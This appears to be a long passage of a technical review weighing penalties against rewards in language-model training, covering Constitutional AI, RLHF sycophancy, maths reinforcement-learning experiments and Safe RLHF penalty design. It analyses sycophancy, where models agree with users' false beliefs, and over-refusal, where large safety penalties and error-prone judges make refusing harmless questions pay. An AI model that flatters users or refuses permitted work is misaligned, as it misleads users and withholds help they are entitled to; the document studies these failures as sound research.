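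Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Cheng, but Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, defend nearly the opposite position. They argue that steering a model away from failures leaves a large region of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe" and gives the model nothing to aim for within it. They also doubt that a list of harms is ever complete, and compare extending it to whack-a-mole, because developers sometimes add a rule only after the damage is done. They want developers to train models towards human flourishing as well, and suggest that this might also prevent sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Neither this suggestion nor Cheng's proposal has been tested. They grant that harm avoidance is easier to measure, and easier to justify to people with different values. This is probably the best reason to start with prohibitions, and it holds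 even if errors are unlimited in number or depend on context.

### Falsification and learning from examples

Cheng traces the asymmetry to the philosopher Karl Popper. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it. Similarly, a rater needs to find only one false sentence to show that a long response isn't fully accurate, but has to check every sentence to confirm that it is.

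Popper's asymmetry reverses for claims that something exists. One black swan proves that black swans exist, and no number of white ones disproves it. Similarly, one harmful answer refutes the claim "This model never gives harmful answers", while one helpful answer proves the claim "There is an answer that would help this user". A thousand failed answers neither disprove the second claim nor reveal what the helpful answer is. Negative evidence is therefore more useful for finding faults, and positive evidence for finding something that works.

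Formal learning theory offers firmer support for negative examples. In a model that Gold introduced in 1967, a learner sees strings one at a time and must eventually settle on the set they come from. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains why positive examples alone can fail. If the learner guesses a set that is too large, every example it sees fits the guess, so nothing ever corrects it. For example, if the permitted set is either all whole numbers or some finite list of them, a learner that wrongly guesses all whole numbers needs to see one forbidden number to discover its mistake.

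The same difficulty affects the detection of false statements. According to *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), detecting them from correct examples alone is as hard as Gold's problem, but with labelled negative examples it is always possible in the limit. This is an argument for showing filters bad outputs, but not for showing them only bad outputs, because the learner in the proof sees both kinds. A learner that saw only forbidden items would have the reverse problem, because it could guess that everything is forbidden and no example would contradict it. A safety filter that made this mistake would over-refuse. The proofs also don't establish how many examples of either kind a learner needs.

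### Where sycophancy comes from

Cheng attributes sycophancy to compressing a rater's complex preferences into a single choice. That choice loses much of what the rater values but still reflects agreement with the user, because agreement is simple and correlates with perceived quality. The model therefore learns to agree. On this account, sycophancy is "not a fixable bug", and more preference data cannot remove it.

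*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), which Cheng cites, reaches a more conditional result. It considers prompts in which the user holds a false belief and divides the responses into those that agree and those that correct it. When training pushes only weakly towards higher reward, sycophancy rises if agreeing responses have the higher average score and falls if correcting responses do. Suppose a model agrees 30% of the time and the reward model scores every agreeing response 0.5 higher than every correcting one. Agreement then rises to 41% under the formula given earlier for the best policy, with τ = 1. If correcting responses score 0.5 higher instead, it falls to 21%.

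To test how often reward models favour agreement over correction, researchers generated 64 responses that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it for each of a set of factual questions, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several responses from a model and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more responses, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and decreased on the others. A version of the model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the version without it. But the same preference-based scores also reduced sycophancy on many prompts, which would not happen if every positive preference had this flaw.

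Cheng is right that more data from the same raters won't help if those raters prefer agreement. The bias remains even when Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons. But asking raters what is wrong with a response may not remove the bias either. One possible cause Shapira and colleagues discuss is that raters share the user's misconception. Such raters would mark a correction as an error. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who writes the prompt rates the responses. If so, changing who rates the responses would help more than changing what raters are asked. They see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules, which is partly what Cheng recommends.

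Their own remedy is a penalty that subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. They prove that this is the smallest change to the trained policy that keeps sycophancy from rising. In the example above, subtracting 0.5 brings agreement back to 30%, so a negative signal can repair a reward model that learned from preferences. But the penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, and they warn that neutrality is hard to tell apart from soft endorsement. They did not test the remedy in training.

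Cheng also predicts that more capable models will be less sycophantic and will give shorter, denser answers, because they have learned more about what to leave out. Cheng supports this with informal observation, but Shapira and colleagues cite earlier studies in which sycophancy tended to increase with model size. Shorter answers would be weak evidence anyway, since models trained on ratings from people who simply prefer brevity would give them too.

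### How negative is Constitutional AI?

Cheng's main practical example is Constitutional AI, the Anthropic method in which a model judges responses against written principles. Cheng calls the constitution "primarily negative" and credits its success to yes-or-no prohibitions. The principles Bai and colleagues published only partly fit this description.

In the first of the method's two stages, a model criticises and rewrites its own responses, and developers train it on the rewrites. Nearly all of the 16 pairs of instructions for this stage ask the model to find and remove something harmful or objectionable. One pair is wholly positive and asks for a reply like that of "a thoughtful, empathetic, caring, sensitive friend or therapist".

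In the second stage, a model compares two responses under one of 16 other principles. Three of these list only things to avoid, three list only qualities to seek, such as being thoughtful and cordial, and ten mix the two. Under all 16, the model judges which response is better in some respect. A preference model then learns from these judgments and from human comparisons for helpfulness. This is the pairwise method that Cheng blames for sycophancy, except that an AI judge replaces the human raters on questions of harm.

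The resulting models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human feedback alone. This doesn't prove that prohibitions caused the improvement, because the method also changed the source of the labels and added a stage of self-criticism. Bai and colleagues' previous assistant often gave evasive answers because raters had rewarded evasion in response to harmful prompts. They wanted to correct this too, so several of their principles warn against preachy or overreactive replies.

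In a later experiment, Kundu, Bai and colleagues used a single positive principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They concluded in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) that general and specific principles both have value for steering AI safely. Whether positive or negative wording works better is a separate question that needs studies varying the wording itself.

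Anthropic has since moved further from lists of prohibitions. It released its current constitution on 21 January, as Lawfare reports, about two months before Cheng's paper. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write that they generally favour good values and judgement over strict rules, partly because a narrow rule may teach a broad trait. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. That rule is a positive instruction, so the objection applies to rigid rules whether they require or prohibit something. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic still defends bright lines for a few high-stakes behaviours because they make a model more predictable and easier to test.

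### Which label carries more information

Cheng also claims that a negative label gives a model more information than a positive one, because it rules out a whole region of responses while a positive label indicates a single point. But when a question has ten equally likely answers and only one is right, a positive label gives more information, because it leaves one candidate while a negative label leaves nine.

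In information theory, a label with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so a surprising label carries more than an expected one.

| Share of responses that are correct | Bits in a "correct" label | Bits in an "incorrect" label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 9.97 |

Common labels carry less information in total than rare ones, even though there are more of them. If a model is right 10% of the time, then out of 100 labels, the ten or so "correct" ones carry 33 bits in total and the 90 "incorrect" ones carry 14. GRPO also gives more weight to the rarer outcome.

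Bits measure how surprising a label is, not how useful it is. A label for a rare typo can carry as many bits as a label for equally rare bomb-making instructions. The count also leaves out any explanation the rater gives for the label. Explaining that a response is wrong because it invented a citation can rule out many other responses, but an explanation of why a response is good can be just as general.

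For a model that seldom causes harm, negative labels do carry more information than positive ones. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, the single "harmful" label carries about 10 bits, and the 999 "harmless" labels together carry about 1.4. But a developer who samples at random has to check about 1,000 responses to find the harmful one. Deliberately trying to provoke failures finds them sooner, but it also makes them more common in the sample, so each "harmful" label carries less information.

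## Experiments on problems with checkable answers

A program can mark a maths answer by comparing it with a known solution. The label is almost always right and takes almost no effort to produce, so researchers can train one copy of a model on only its correct answers and another on only its incorrect answers, and see which improves more. Much of the apparent conflict between the results comes from differences in how strong the starting model was and which model wrote the training responses.

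### Training on right or wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues ran the comparison on two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, using the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of high-school problems. For each batch, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems. Every token in a solution received +1 if the final answer was correct and −1 if it was wrong. For comparison, the team also trained with PPO and GRPO, which use both kinds of solution. The team then sampled 256 answers to each test problem from the 7B model to estimate Pass@k. On the MATH test problems, the percentages solved were:

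| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 83.7 | 91.6 | 96.9 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 96.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 95.5 |

Negative-only training raised Pass@1 by 12.5 points, nearly as much as PPO's 13.4, although no update rewarded a correct answer. Positive-only training raised it by 10.9 points but left the model worse than before when it was allowed four or more attempts. Negative-only training didn't improve Pass@256. It made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but helped it solve few new problems.

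Positive-only training did best at a single attempt on two smaller sets of competition problems. It scored 11.6% on AIME 2025 and 62.6% on AMC23, while negative-only training scored 10.0% and 60.9%. Positive-only training again lost its lead with more attempts. On AMC23 it scored below the untrained model from eight attempts on, and on AIME 2025 the two scored roughly the same from 16 attempts on.

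The AIME figures are weak evidence because the test has only 30 problems. At 256 attempts, the negative-only model solved 16 of them, the untrained model 14 and the positive-only model 13. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) left the 2024 AIME out of their tests in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* because its results were so noisy.

The two runs also didn't get equal amounts of training. When the model answers 70% of a batch correctly, positive-only training uses about 5,700 of the 8,192 solutions and negative-only training about 2,500, and the gap widens as the model improves. Negative-only training may have preserved some of the variety simply because it used fewer solutions. But this can't be the whole explanation, since negative-only training also produced the larger gain in Pass@1 on MATH.

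The contrast was sharper with Qwen3-4B. It has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and a non-thinking mode. In thinking mode it already solved 94.5% of the MATH test problems at the first attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained it in non-thinking mode to see whether this ability would carry over. Negative-only training raised non-thinking accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, and GRPO raised it to 93.9%. Positive-only training brought no improvement, and it made Pass@k significantly worse on MATH and AMC23. They attribute this to rewards reinforcing the way of answering already dominant in non-thinking mode and suppressing better ones.

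This is the most impressive result for penalties, but also the most favourable case for them, because the model was already known to have the ability. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that such cases may be common in maths. Across several model families, it finds that reinforcement learning mostly reranks tokens the starting model already favours, at a small number of positions where the model is uncertain. A method that trains only at those positions uses much less compute and matched or beat full reinforcement learning on maths benchmarks. If improvement mostly requires reranking, it is less surprising that a penalty can achieve it.

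### Giving rewards a tenth of the weight

Zhu and colleagues also tried a compromise, Weighted-REINFORCE, which keeps the penalty at −1 but cuts the reward from +1 to +0.1. If 70% of the answers are correct, ordinary REINFORCE has a total positive weight of 0.7 per sampled answer and a total negative weight of 0.3. Weighted-REINFORCE reduces the positive weight to 0.07 and leaves the negative weight at 0.3, so the model still learns mainly from its errors but also slightly from its successes.

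On MATH, this variant matched PPO's 76.6% at one attempt, and no other method beat it at any number of attempts up to 64. On AIME 2025, it had the best or joint-best score at every number of attempts except one. On AMC23, it solved 39 of the 40 problems within 256 attempts, one fewer than the negative-only model. These differences are small, and the experiments tested only one weight, so they show that a reduced reward can work but not that a tenth is the right weight.

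Zhu and colleagues also suggest avoiding the decline in long negative-only runs by using negative-only training as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning, but they leave this to future work. They note that all their rewards were binary, so they don't know how either signal would perform if a grader scored intermediate steps or a subjective quality. They limit their recommendation of the weighted variant to models with strong prior knowledge, such as Qwen.

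### How close positive-only training comes

Xiong and colleagues tested positive-only training on a Qwen model and a Llama model, and it performed nearly as well as the best methods on both. Their simplest method, RAFT, samples four answers per problem, throws away the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. RAFT++ adds the probability ratio and clipping that PPO and GRPO use. The problems came from Numina-Math, a set of about 860,000. The team tuned each method's settings separately. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on three maths benchmarks with 16 answers per problem.

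| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT (positive-only) | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ (positive-only) | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE with +1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++, which leaves out penalties, finished within a point of GRPO on both models. It finished 2.2 and 3.4 points ahead of plain REINFORCE, which adds penalties in the crudest way.

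This conflicts less with the results of Zhu and colleagues than it seems to. Average accuracy is the same as Pass@1, and they also found positive-only training close behind on that measure. The large deficit appeared at many attempts, which Xiong and colleagues didn't measure. Xiong and colleagues did measure entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates it on a few. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, but its entropy fell quickly, its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. When Xiong and colleagues let rewards raise a token's probability by up to 28% per batch instead of 20%, the Llama model kept more of its entropy and did better later in training. So positive-only training doesn't inevitably reduce variety, although it seems to cause some loss by default.

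They traced much of the harm in plain REINFORCE to problems on which all the sampled answers were wrong. In tests on the Llama model, dropping those problems produced the largest gain in training reward, while dropping problems with only correct answers had little effect. When a wrong answer to such a hard problem is penalized, the answers that become more likely are probably wrong too.

This may also be why penalties worked so well for Zhu and colleagues, who kept such problems in their negative-only run. If the Qwen model solved every problem 63% of the time, its starting score on MATH, it would fail all eight attempts on about one problem in 2,800. The Llama model, at its starting average of 13%, would fail all four attempts on 57% of problems. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the true gap is smaller, but the Llama model must still have failed every attempt on far more problems.

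Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage over plain REINFORCE is that it ignores these problems, since identical rewards give advantages of zero. That can't be the full explanation, because one of their variants changes plain REINFORCE only by subtracting the group's mean reward. This also gives every uniformly wrong group an advantage of zero, yet it didn't improve the reward. The best variant dropped groups whose answers were all correct or all wrong, and kept raw rewards of +1 and −1 for the rest. It reached 56.4% on Qwen and 28.5% on Llama, just ahead of GRPO. Penalties were therefore useful on problems where the model also had a correct answer to learn from.

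Another possible reason they offer for the weakness of plain penalties is that the final answer gives little information about what went wrong. If a solution has nine sound steps and one arithmetic error, every token gets −1, including those in the sound steps.

### When the responses come from an older model

In all of these comparisons, the training answers came from the current version of the model or a recent one. Large training runs often have to use older answers, because some machines generate responses while others update the model, and rewards that depend on running a program or completing a task on the web can take minutes or hours to arrive. By then the model may have changed so much that it would no longer make the same mistake.

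Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model has less to learn from another model's failures than from its own, and should therefore give more weight to positive signals when the data is old. They studied REINFORCE with an adjustable baseline V, so that each response has a weight of r − V. They prove, for a simple policy with one logit per answer, that if V is below the average reward of the older model that wrote the responses, training leads to a policy at least as good as that model, usually one that can still give several answers. If V is at or above that average, the policy generally collapses to a single answer, which may not be the best one.

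Suppose, for example, that the older model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong one with probability 0.2. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, its average reward is 0.8. The push on each answer's logit has two parts. The first is the older model's probability for the answer times r − V, which stays constant because the data is fixed. The second lowers the logit in proportion to the answer's current probability, with a strength equal to the average reward minus V.

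If V is 0.8, the fixed pushes are +0.10, +0.06 and −0.16, and the pull has a strength of zero. The more common correct answer grows relative to the other at every step until it has all the probability. If V is 0.4, the fixed pushes are +0.30, +0.18 and −0.08, and the pull has a strength of 0.4. The pull holds the leading answer back more as it grows, and the two correct answers settle at 65% and 35%. The wrong answer disappears in both cases.

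Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, using rewards of +1 and −1 and replacing the answer-writing model only once every 250 steps. They set the baseline to each problem's average reward plus a shift. Training accuracy improved as the shift rose from −0.5 towards zero, and test accuracy did too, though less clearly. At zero and above, both collapsed, and higher shifts made this happen sooner. All seven runs with a shift of exactly zero collapsed. They recommend a shift of −0.1, which made training more stable. Results on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct were similar.

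This is good evidence against letting penalties dominate on old data, but it doesn't support dropping them. If half the answers are correct, a shift of −0.1 changes the weights from +1 and −1 to +1.1 and −0.9. Removing the penalty entirely would take a shift of −1. Among the stable settings, accuracy was generally higher when the shift was closer to zero, so most of the penalty was worth keeping.

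The extra stability also may not come from favouring successes. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the weight of every response, including wrong ones. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that this amounts to ordinary REINFORCE plus a term that makes the model imitate everything the older model wrote. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* likewise interprets it as a way to keep the policy from moving too far from its data. Softening the penalty and adding this term are mathematically the same change here, so Arnal and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

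*ASymPO* (2026) describes another way old data can upset the balance. The positive and negative parts of the loss can be unequal even though the advantages in a group sum to zero, because each response's contribution also depends on how improbable it is under the current model. If a correct answer has an average negative log-probability of 0.5 per token and a wrong one has 2, advantages of +1 and −1 contribute terms of size 0.5 and 2 to the loss, so the penalty dominates. This imbalance can make training unstable.

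*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), which proposes a rival method, later compared Arnal and colleagues' method with GRPO on off-policy data, with mixed results. Lowering the baseline, as Arnal and colleagues do, raised average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks from 46.4% to 48.4%. Accuracy rose by 9 points on MATH500 and by between 3 and 6 on three others, but fell on the small competition sets, by 4.5 points on AMC23, 4.3 on AIME 2025 and 1.1 on AIME 2024.

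Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) keep the negative examples but change how they are weighted. Importance sampling, the standard correction for old data, multiplies each response's weight by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. For a wrong answer, this factor shrinks as the current model becomes less likely to give that answer, so the penalty fades when it is no longer needed. For a correct answer that the current model rarely gives, the same factor would shrink the reward where it is most useful. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* therefore applies the correction differently to correct and wrong answers. Training remained stable without any pull towards the starting model, even on entirely fixed data, and the method improved both writing and checking solutions on the maths benchmarks GSM8K and MATH.

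### Learning from near misses

In the experiments so far, every wrong answer counted the same. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, studied which wrong answers are worth learning from and how many a model needs. They fine-tuned two copies of a language model, one on questions with correct answers and the other on questions with wrong answers. To answer a multiple-choice question, they computed each option's log-likelihood under both copies, subtracted the second from the first, and chose the option with the highest result. They call the combination Likra, for likelihood ratio.

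They tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the best continuation of a short text. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Before training | Correct answers only | Likra, with wrong answers too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, Mistral-7B | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| ARC, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| HellaSwag, Mistral-7B | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
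| HellaSwag, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

Most of the gain on ARC came early. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 points for Mistral-7B, while each doubling of the correct answers added less than one point on average. Hamdan and Yuret estimate that during this phase a negative example can improve accuracy ten times as much as a positive one. Correct answers were almost unnecessary, since the learning curve looked much the same when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the copy trained on them with the original model.

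The steepness of that curve is probably somewhat misleading. Before any training, the two copies are identical, so the subtraction gives zero for every option and accuracy starts at chance. Part of the early climb may just be recovering accuracy the original model already had without the subtraction. This doesn't affect the final accuracies, and a lead of 15 points over ordinary fine-tuning on ARC is large.

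To find out which errors help most, they trained the negative copy on three kinds of wrong answer. The first was another option from the same question, such as "salt water" for "Which substance is a compound?", where the correct answer is table salt. The second was an answer to a different science question, and the third was text from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano". The plausible errors helped most, but even the unrelated text brought accuracy to about 70%, more than ordinary fine-tuning had achieved.

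They also tracked the probability each copy gave to each kind of answer. Training on correct answers made correct answers more likely but hardly reduced the probability of the most tempting wrong one. Training on wrong answers made tempting errors much more likely and correct answers less likely, although that copy had seen no correct answers during fine-tuning. Subtracting its scores therefore penalizes exactly the options that the other copy fails to reject. Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't have taught the model much science, so it must have had the knowledge already. Zhu and colleagues explain their results the same way.

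The negative copy may have learned what wrong options look like rather than what errors are typical. People who write tests have habits, and in HellaSwag a language model wrote the wrong endings, so a model could gain a lot by recognising machine-written text. Unrelated text also worked on ARC, which suggests that the subtraction helps even when the negative copy knows nothing about typical science errors. But the extra gain from near misses could come from learning either those errors or the look of wrong options.

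Each copy in Likra learns by imitation, and the negative signal enters only when one copy's score is subtracted from the other's. The method therefore doesn't make a model that writes text less likely to give a bad answer, and Likra can't easily generate answers itself. It is better evidence about recognising bad answers than about training a model not to give them, so it is more relevant to designing output filters than to choosing a reward scheme.

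Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested near misses in actual training. They first trained a model to make convincing mistakes, giving the highest reward to properly formatted solutions with wrong final answers. The reward rose further if a reward model and an AI judge rated the reasoning highly. Correct answers received little reward, and badly formatted responses received −1. They then used DPO to further train three models that had already been through GRPO, with each model's own correct solutions as the preferred responses and the convincing mistakes as the rejected ones.

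For comparison, they used ordinary wrong answers and errors from a generator trained with an AI judge's ratings as the rejected responses. They also tried fine-tuning directly on wrong reasoning. The table gives the average score over five maths tests and two science tests.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| then imitation of wrong reasoning | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
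| then DPO against ordinary errors | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| then DPO against judge-guided errors | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| then DPO against convincing errors | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Di and colleagues print lower averages than these because they divide the sum of the seven scores by eight. The ranking is the same either way. In their abstract, they claim an average improvement of 2.03% over the models trained with reinforcement learning, but the gains calculated from the individual scores are only 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 points. Solving one more problem on a 30-problem AIME test would raise this average by about half a point, so the gains could easily be noise. On the 7B model, the score on ARC rose from 85.7 to 90.4, while the score on GPQA, a harder science test, fell from 39.9 to 36.4.

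Adding other kinds of negative examples left the model worse than GRPO alone in all nine cases, by as much as 4.4 points. Di and colleagues think this happened because ordinary errors are too easy to tell from correct solutions. Most ordinary errors were slips in logic, whereas the convincing ones more often applied a false fact or theorem within an otherwise coherent argument. The squeezing effect is another possible explanation, if the models already assigned the ordinary errors low probability. Neither explanation is certain, but developers should probably care more about the quality of negative examples than the number.

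### When the judge can be wrong

The reward model that Di and colleagues built also shows how much these experiments depend on a reliable checker. It picked the correct solution in 98.9% of pairs when they first evaluated it, but in 81.4% of new pairs from MATH-500. On those new pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 72.7% and the model from which the reward model was trained did no better than chance. In one example, the reward model gave a correct solution +3.21, an ordinary wrong one −3.13 and a convincing wrong one +3.34. A program that compares final answers would have rejected both wrong solutions. A developer who relied on the reward model would have rewarded the convincing one, which seems to be the kind of error most worth penalising.

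No program can check whether a response is harmful as reliably as it can check a sum, so safety training has to rely on people or models that make errors. When harm is rare, those errors make penalties less accurate than rewards. Suppose 5% of responses are harmful, and a judge catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 responses, it correctly flags 450 and wrongly flags 475. More than half of all penalties then fall on harmless responses, while only about one reward in 180 goes to a harmful one. In a negative-only run with these labels, most of the training would discourage acceptable behaviour. Zhu and colleagues did not have this problem because the answers they penalised were actually wrong.

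On maths problems, a model also cannot avoid penalties by refusing to answer. Negative-only training penalises a blank answer like any other wrong answer, whereas training that penalises only harm does not penalise refusals.

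## Experiments on preference and safety training

Penalties for harm don't discourage refusals, so safety training also needs a signal that rewards useful answers. Ordinary RLHF combines the two signals in one score, and since 2023 researchers have tried several ways to separate them.

### Separating good examples from bad ones

DPO trains on pairs, so every rejected response needs a preferred response to the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed this requirement in *KTO*, which trains on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable and gives each label its own weight. Let h be the logarithm of a response's current probability divided by its probability under the starting model, and let z measure how far the model as a whole has drifted from that starting model. With σ and β as in DPO, the losses are:

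Desirable response: w_D × [1 − σ(β(h − z))]

Undesirable response: w_U × [1 − σ(β(z − h))]

Neither loss can fall below zero, and a response's effect on training shrinks once its probability has moved far enough in the right direction. KTO's penalty is therefore bounded, unlike a plain log-probability penalty. The weights can also correct for uneven data. With 1,000 desirable examples and 9,000 undesirable ones, setting w_D to 9 and w_U to 1 gives both kinds the same total weight.

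In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. It could match DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples, so a training set can consist mostly of undesirable examples if the few desirable ones are given more weight.

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) went further in *Negating Negatives*, where people label only the rejected responses. They argued that the preferred responses in safety datasets are often barely better than the rejected ones. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization, compares each rejected response y− with K responses that the model generated itself. Leaving out a refinement that uses different reference models for the two halves, the loss is

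−log σ((β/K) × Σ log[π(y_i)/π₀(y_i)] − α × log[π(y−)/π₀(y−)])

Duan and colleagues modified DPO by replacing the preferred response with the average of the model's own responses. They reported responses that were less harmful and more informative than those of strong baselines, and of comparable quality. The loss still contains a positive signal, because it raises the probability of the model's own responses while lowering that of the rejected one. The result is therefore evidence that training can do without human-approved answers, but not that it can do without a positive term.

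### Putting a price on harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had separated the judgements instead of the examples a few months earlier, in *Safe RLHF*. Raters compare responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The first set of comparisons trains a reward model r, and the second trains a cost model c, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, restate the objective, which also includes the usual pull towards the starting model:

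maximise the average of r, while keeping the average of c at or below a limit d

In practice, the algorithm trains on r − λ(c − d). It raises λ while the average cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. Chittepu and colleagues describe λ as a "shadow price for harmfulness". For example, a response with a reward of 4 and a cost of 2 scores half a point higher than one with a reward of 2 and a cost of −1 when λ = 0.5, but one point lower when λ = 1.

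Three rounds of this training cut harmful responses by Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, from 53% to about 2% on Dai and colleagues' own test prompts. They also tried fixed values of λ and found that the adjustable λ gave a better balance.

Most later work kept the separate judgement of harm but tried to simplify the training. According to *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), SACPO trains for helpfulness first and then for safety, while CDPO and CAN use reward and cost models to prepare preference pairs for DPO-style training. SafeDPO needs neither model, only a safe or unsafe label on each response. Other successors tightened the limit on average cost. HC-RLHF replaces it with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

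Chittepu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and apply the penalty when it answers. In the simplest version, the model writes several responses and the system picks the one with the highest r − λc. They prove that the average cost of the best policy never rises as λ rises, so a simple search on a small set of prompts can find the λ that meets a given cost limit.

### When a penalty becomes a prohibition

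Recent methods often replace the graded cost with a yes-or-no label:

safe reward = r − C × s

Here s is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and C is a fixed penalty. The penalty multiplies the probability of every unsafe response by e^(−C/τ) before rescaling, according to the formula for the best policy given earlier. Suppose 20% of a model's responses to a prompt are unsafe, all responses are equally helpful, and τ is 1. The unsafe share falls to 8.4% at C = 1, 0.17% at C = 5 and 0.001% at C = 10. A large penalty acts as a hard constraint, because as C grows without limit, the best policy approaches the most helpful one that never gives an unsafe response.

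This is stricter than Safe RLHF, which limits only the average cost. If the limit is 0, nine harmless responses with a cost of −1 each can offset one harmful response with a cost of 9. With a large C, no number of harmless responses can offset the harmful one.

But the judge that assigns the label makes mistakes, and a large penalty C magnifies their effect. Suppose a useful answer scores 3, a refusal scores 0, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers but never flags a refusal. Answering a harmless question then scores 3 − 0.1C on average, which is 1 at C = 20 and −2 at C = 50. Refusing scores higher than answering once C exceeds 30.

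The penalty also has to be large enough to deter harmful answers. If a harmful answer would earn 3 for helpfulness and the judge catches 90% of such answers, refusing scores higher on average once C exceeds 3.3. A developer in this example can choose any C between 3.3 and 30. The ratio of the upper limit to the lower limit equals the ratio of the judge's recall to its false positive rate, here 90% to 10%. A more accurate judge widens the range, but if the judge ever flags harmless answers, a C meant to approximate infinity is above the range.

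This calculation assumes that the model can't predict which harmless answers the judge will flag. If the judge flagged every answer about locks and nothing else, the overall rate might still be 10%, but refusing would be the better choice on lock questions once C exceeded 3, and never on other questions. Any C high enough to deter harmful answers would then also make the model better off refusing lock questions. Flagging refusals as well makes refusing less attractive. If the judge flags 5% of them, the threshold in the original calculation rises from C = 30 to C = 60.

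Real judges can be far worse than the one in the example. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) collected responses from a Safe RLHF model to 1,000 of their own prompts. Their experts confirmed 714 responses as safe. Safe RLHF's cost model had marked only 94 as safe, and the experts agreed with 86 of those, so the cost model must have flagged at least 88% of the 714. If all of these were useful answers and the model never flagged refusals, refusing would score better than answering from C = 3.4. In fact it flagged some refusals too, including one that told the user social engineering was "dangerous and unethical" and not to attempt it. Pandit and colleagues think the model reacts to alarming words instead of to what a response means.

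They also blame the pairwise comparisons used to train the cost model. Safe RLHF trains this model on both comparisons and safety labels, and five responses to one prompt yield ten comparisons but only five labels. When both responses in a comparison are safe, the comparison still pushes up the cost of the less safe one, which can outweigh the label that marks it as safe.

### Testing larger and fixed penalties

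Nguyen and colleagues tested how large C should be in May 2026. Their method, Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO), adapts DPO to the safe reward above. They derive how many times likelier the best safe policy should make one response than another, and train the model to match that ratio. A common way of measuring the mismatch turns their loss into SafeDPO's:

−log σ(u + C × (s_w − s_l))

Here u is DPO's usual measure of how far the model has shifted towards favouring the winner over the loser, and s_w and s_l are their safety labels. If the winner is safe and the loser unsafe, the model has to favour the winner by an extra margin of C before the training signal weakens.

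When the more helpful response is unsafe, a large C should reverse the preference, but in practice it makes training unstable. Nguyen and colleagues therefore swap the responses in such pairs before training, so that the unsafe one becomes the loser. They also drop pairs in which both responses are unsafe. Pairs of two safe responses remain, and if both are refusals, likelihood displacement can make refusals rarer.

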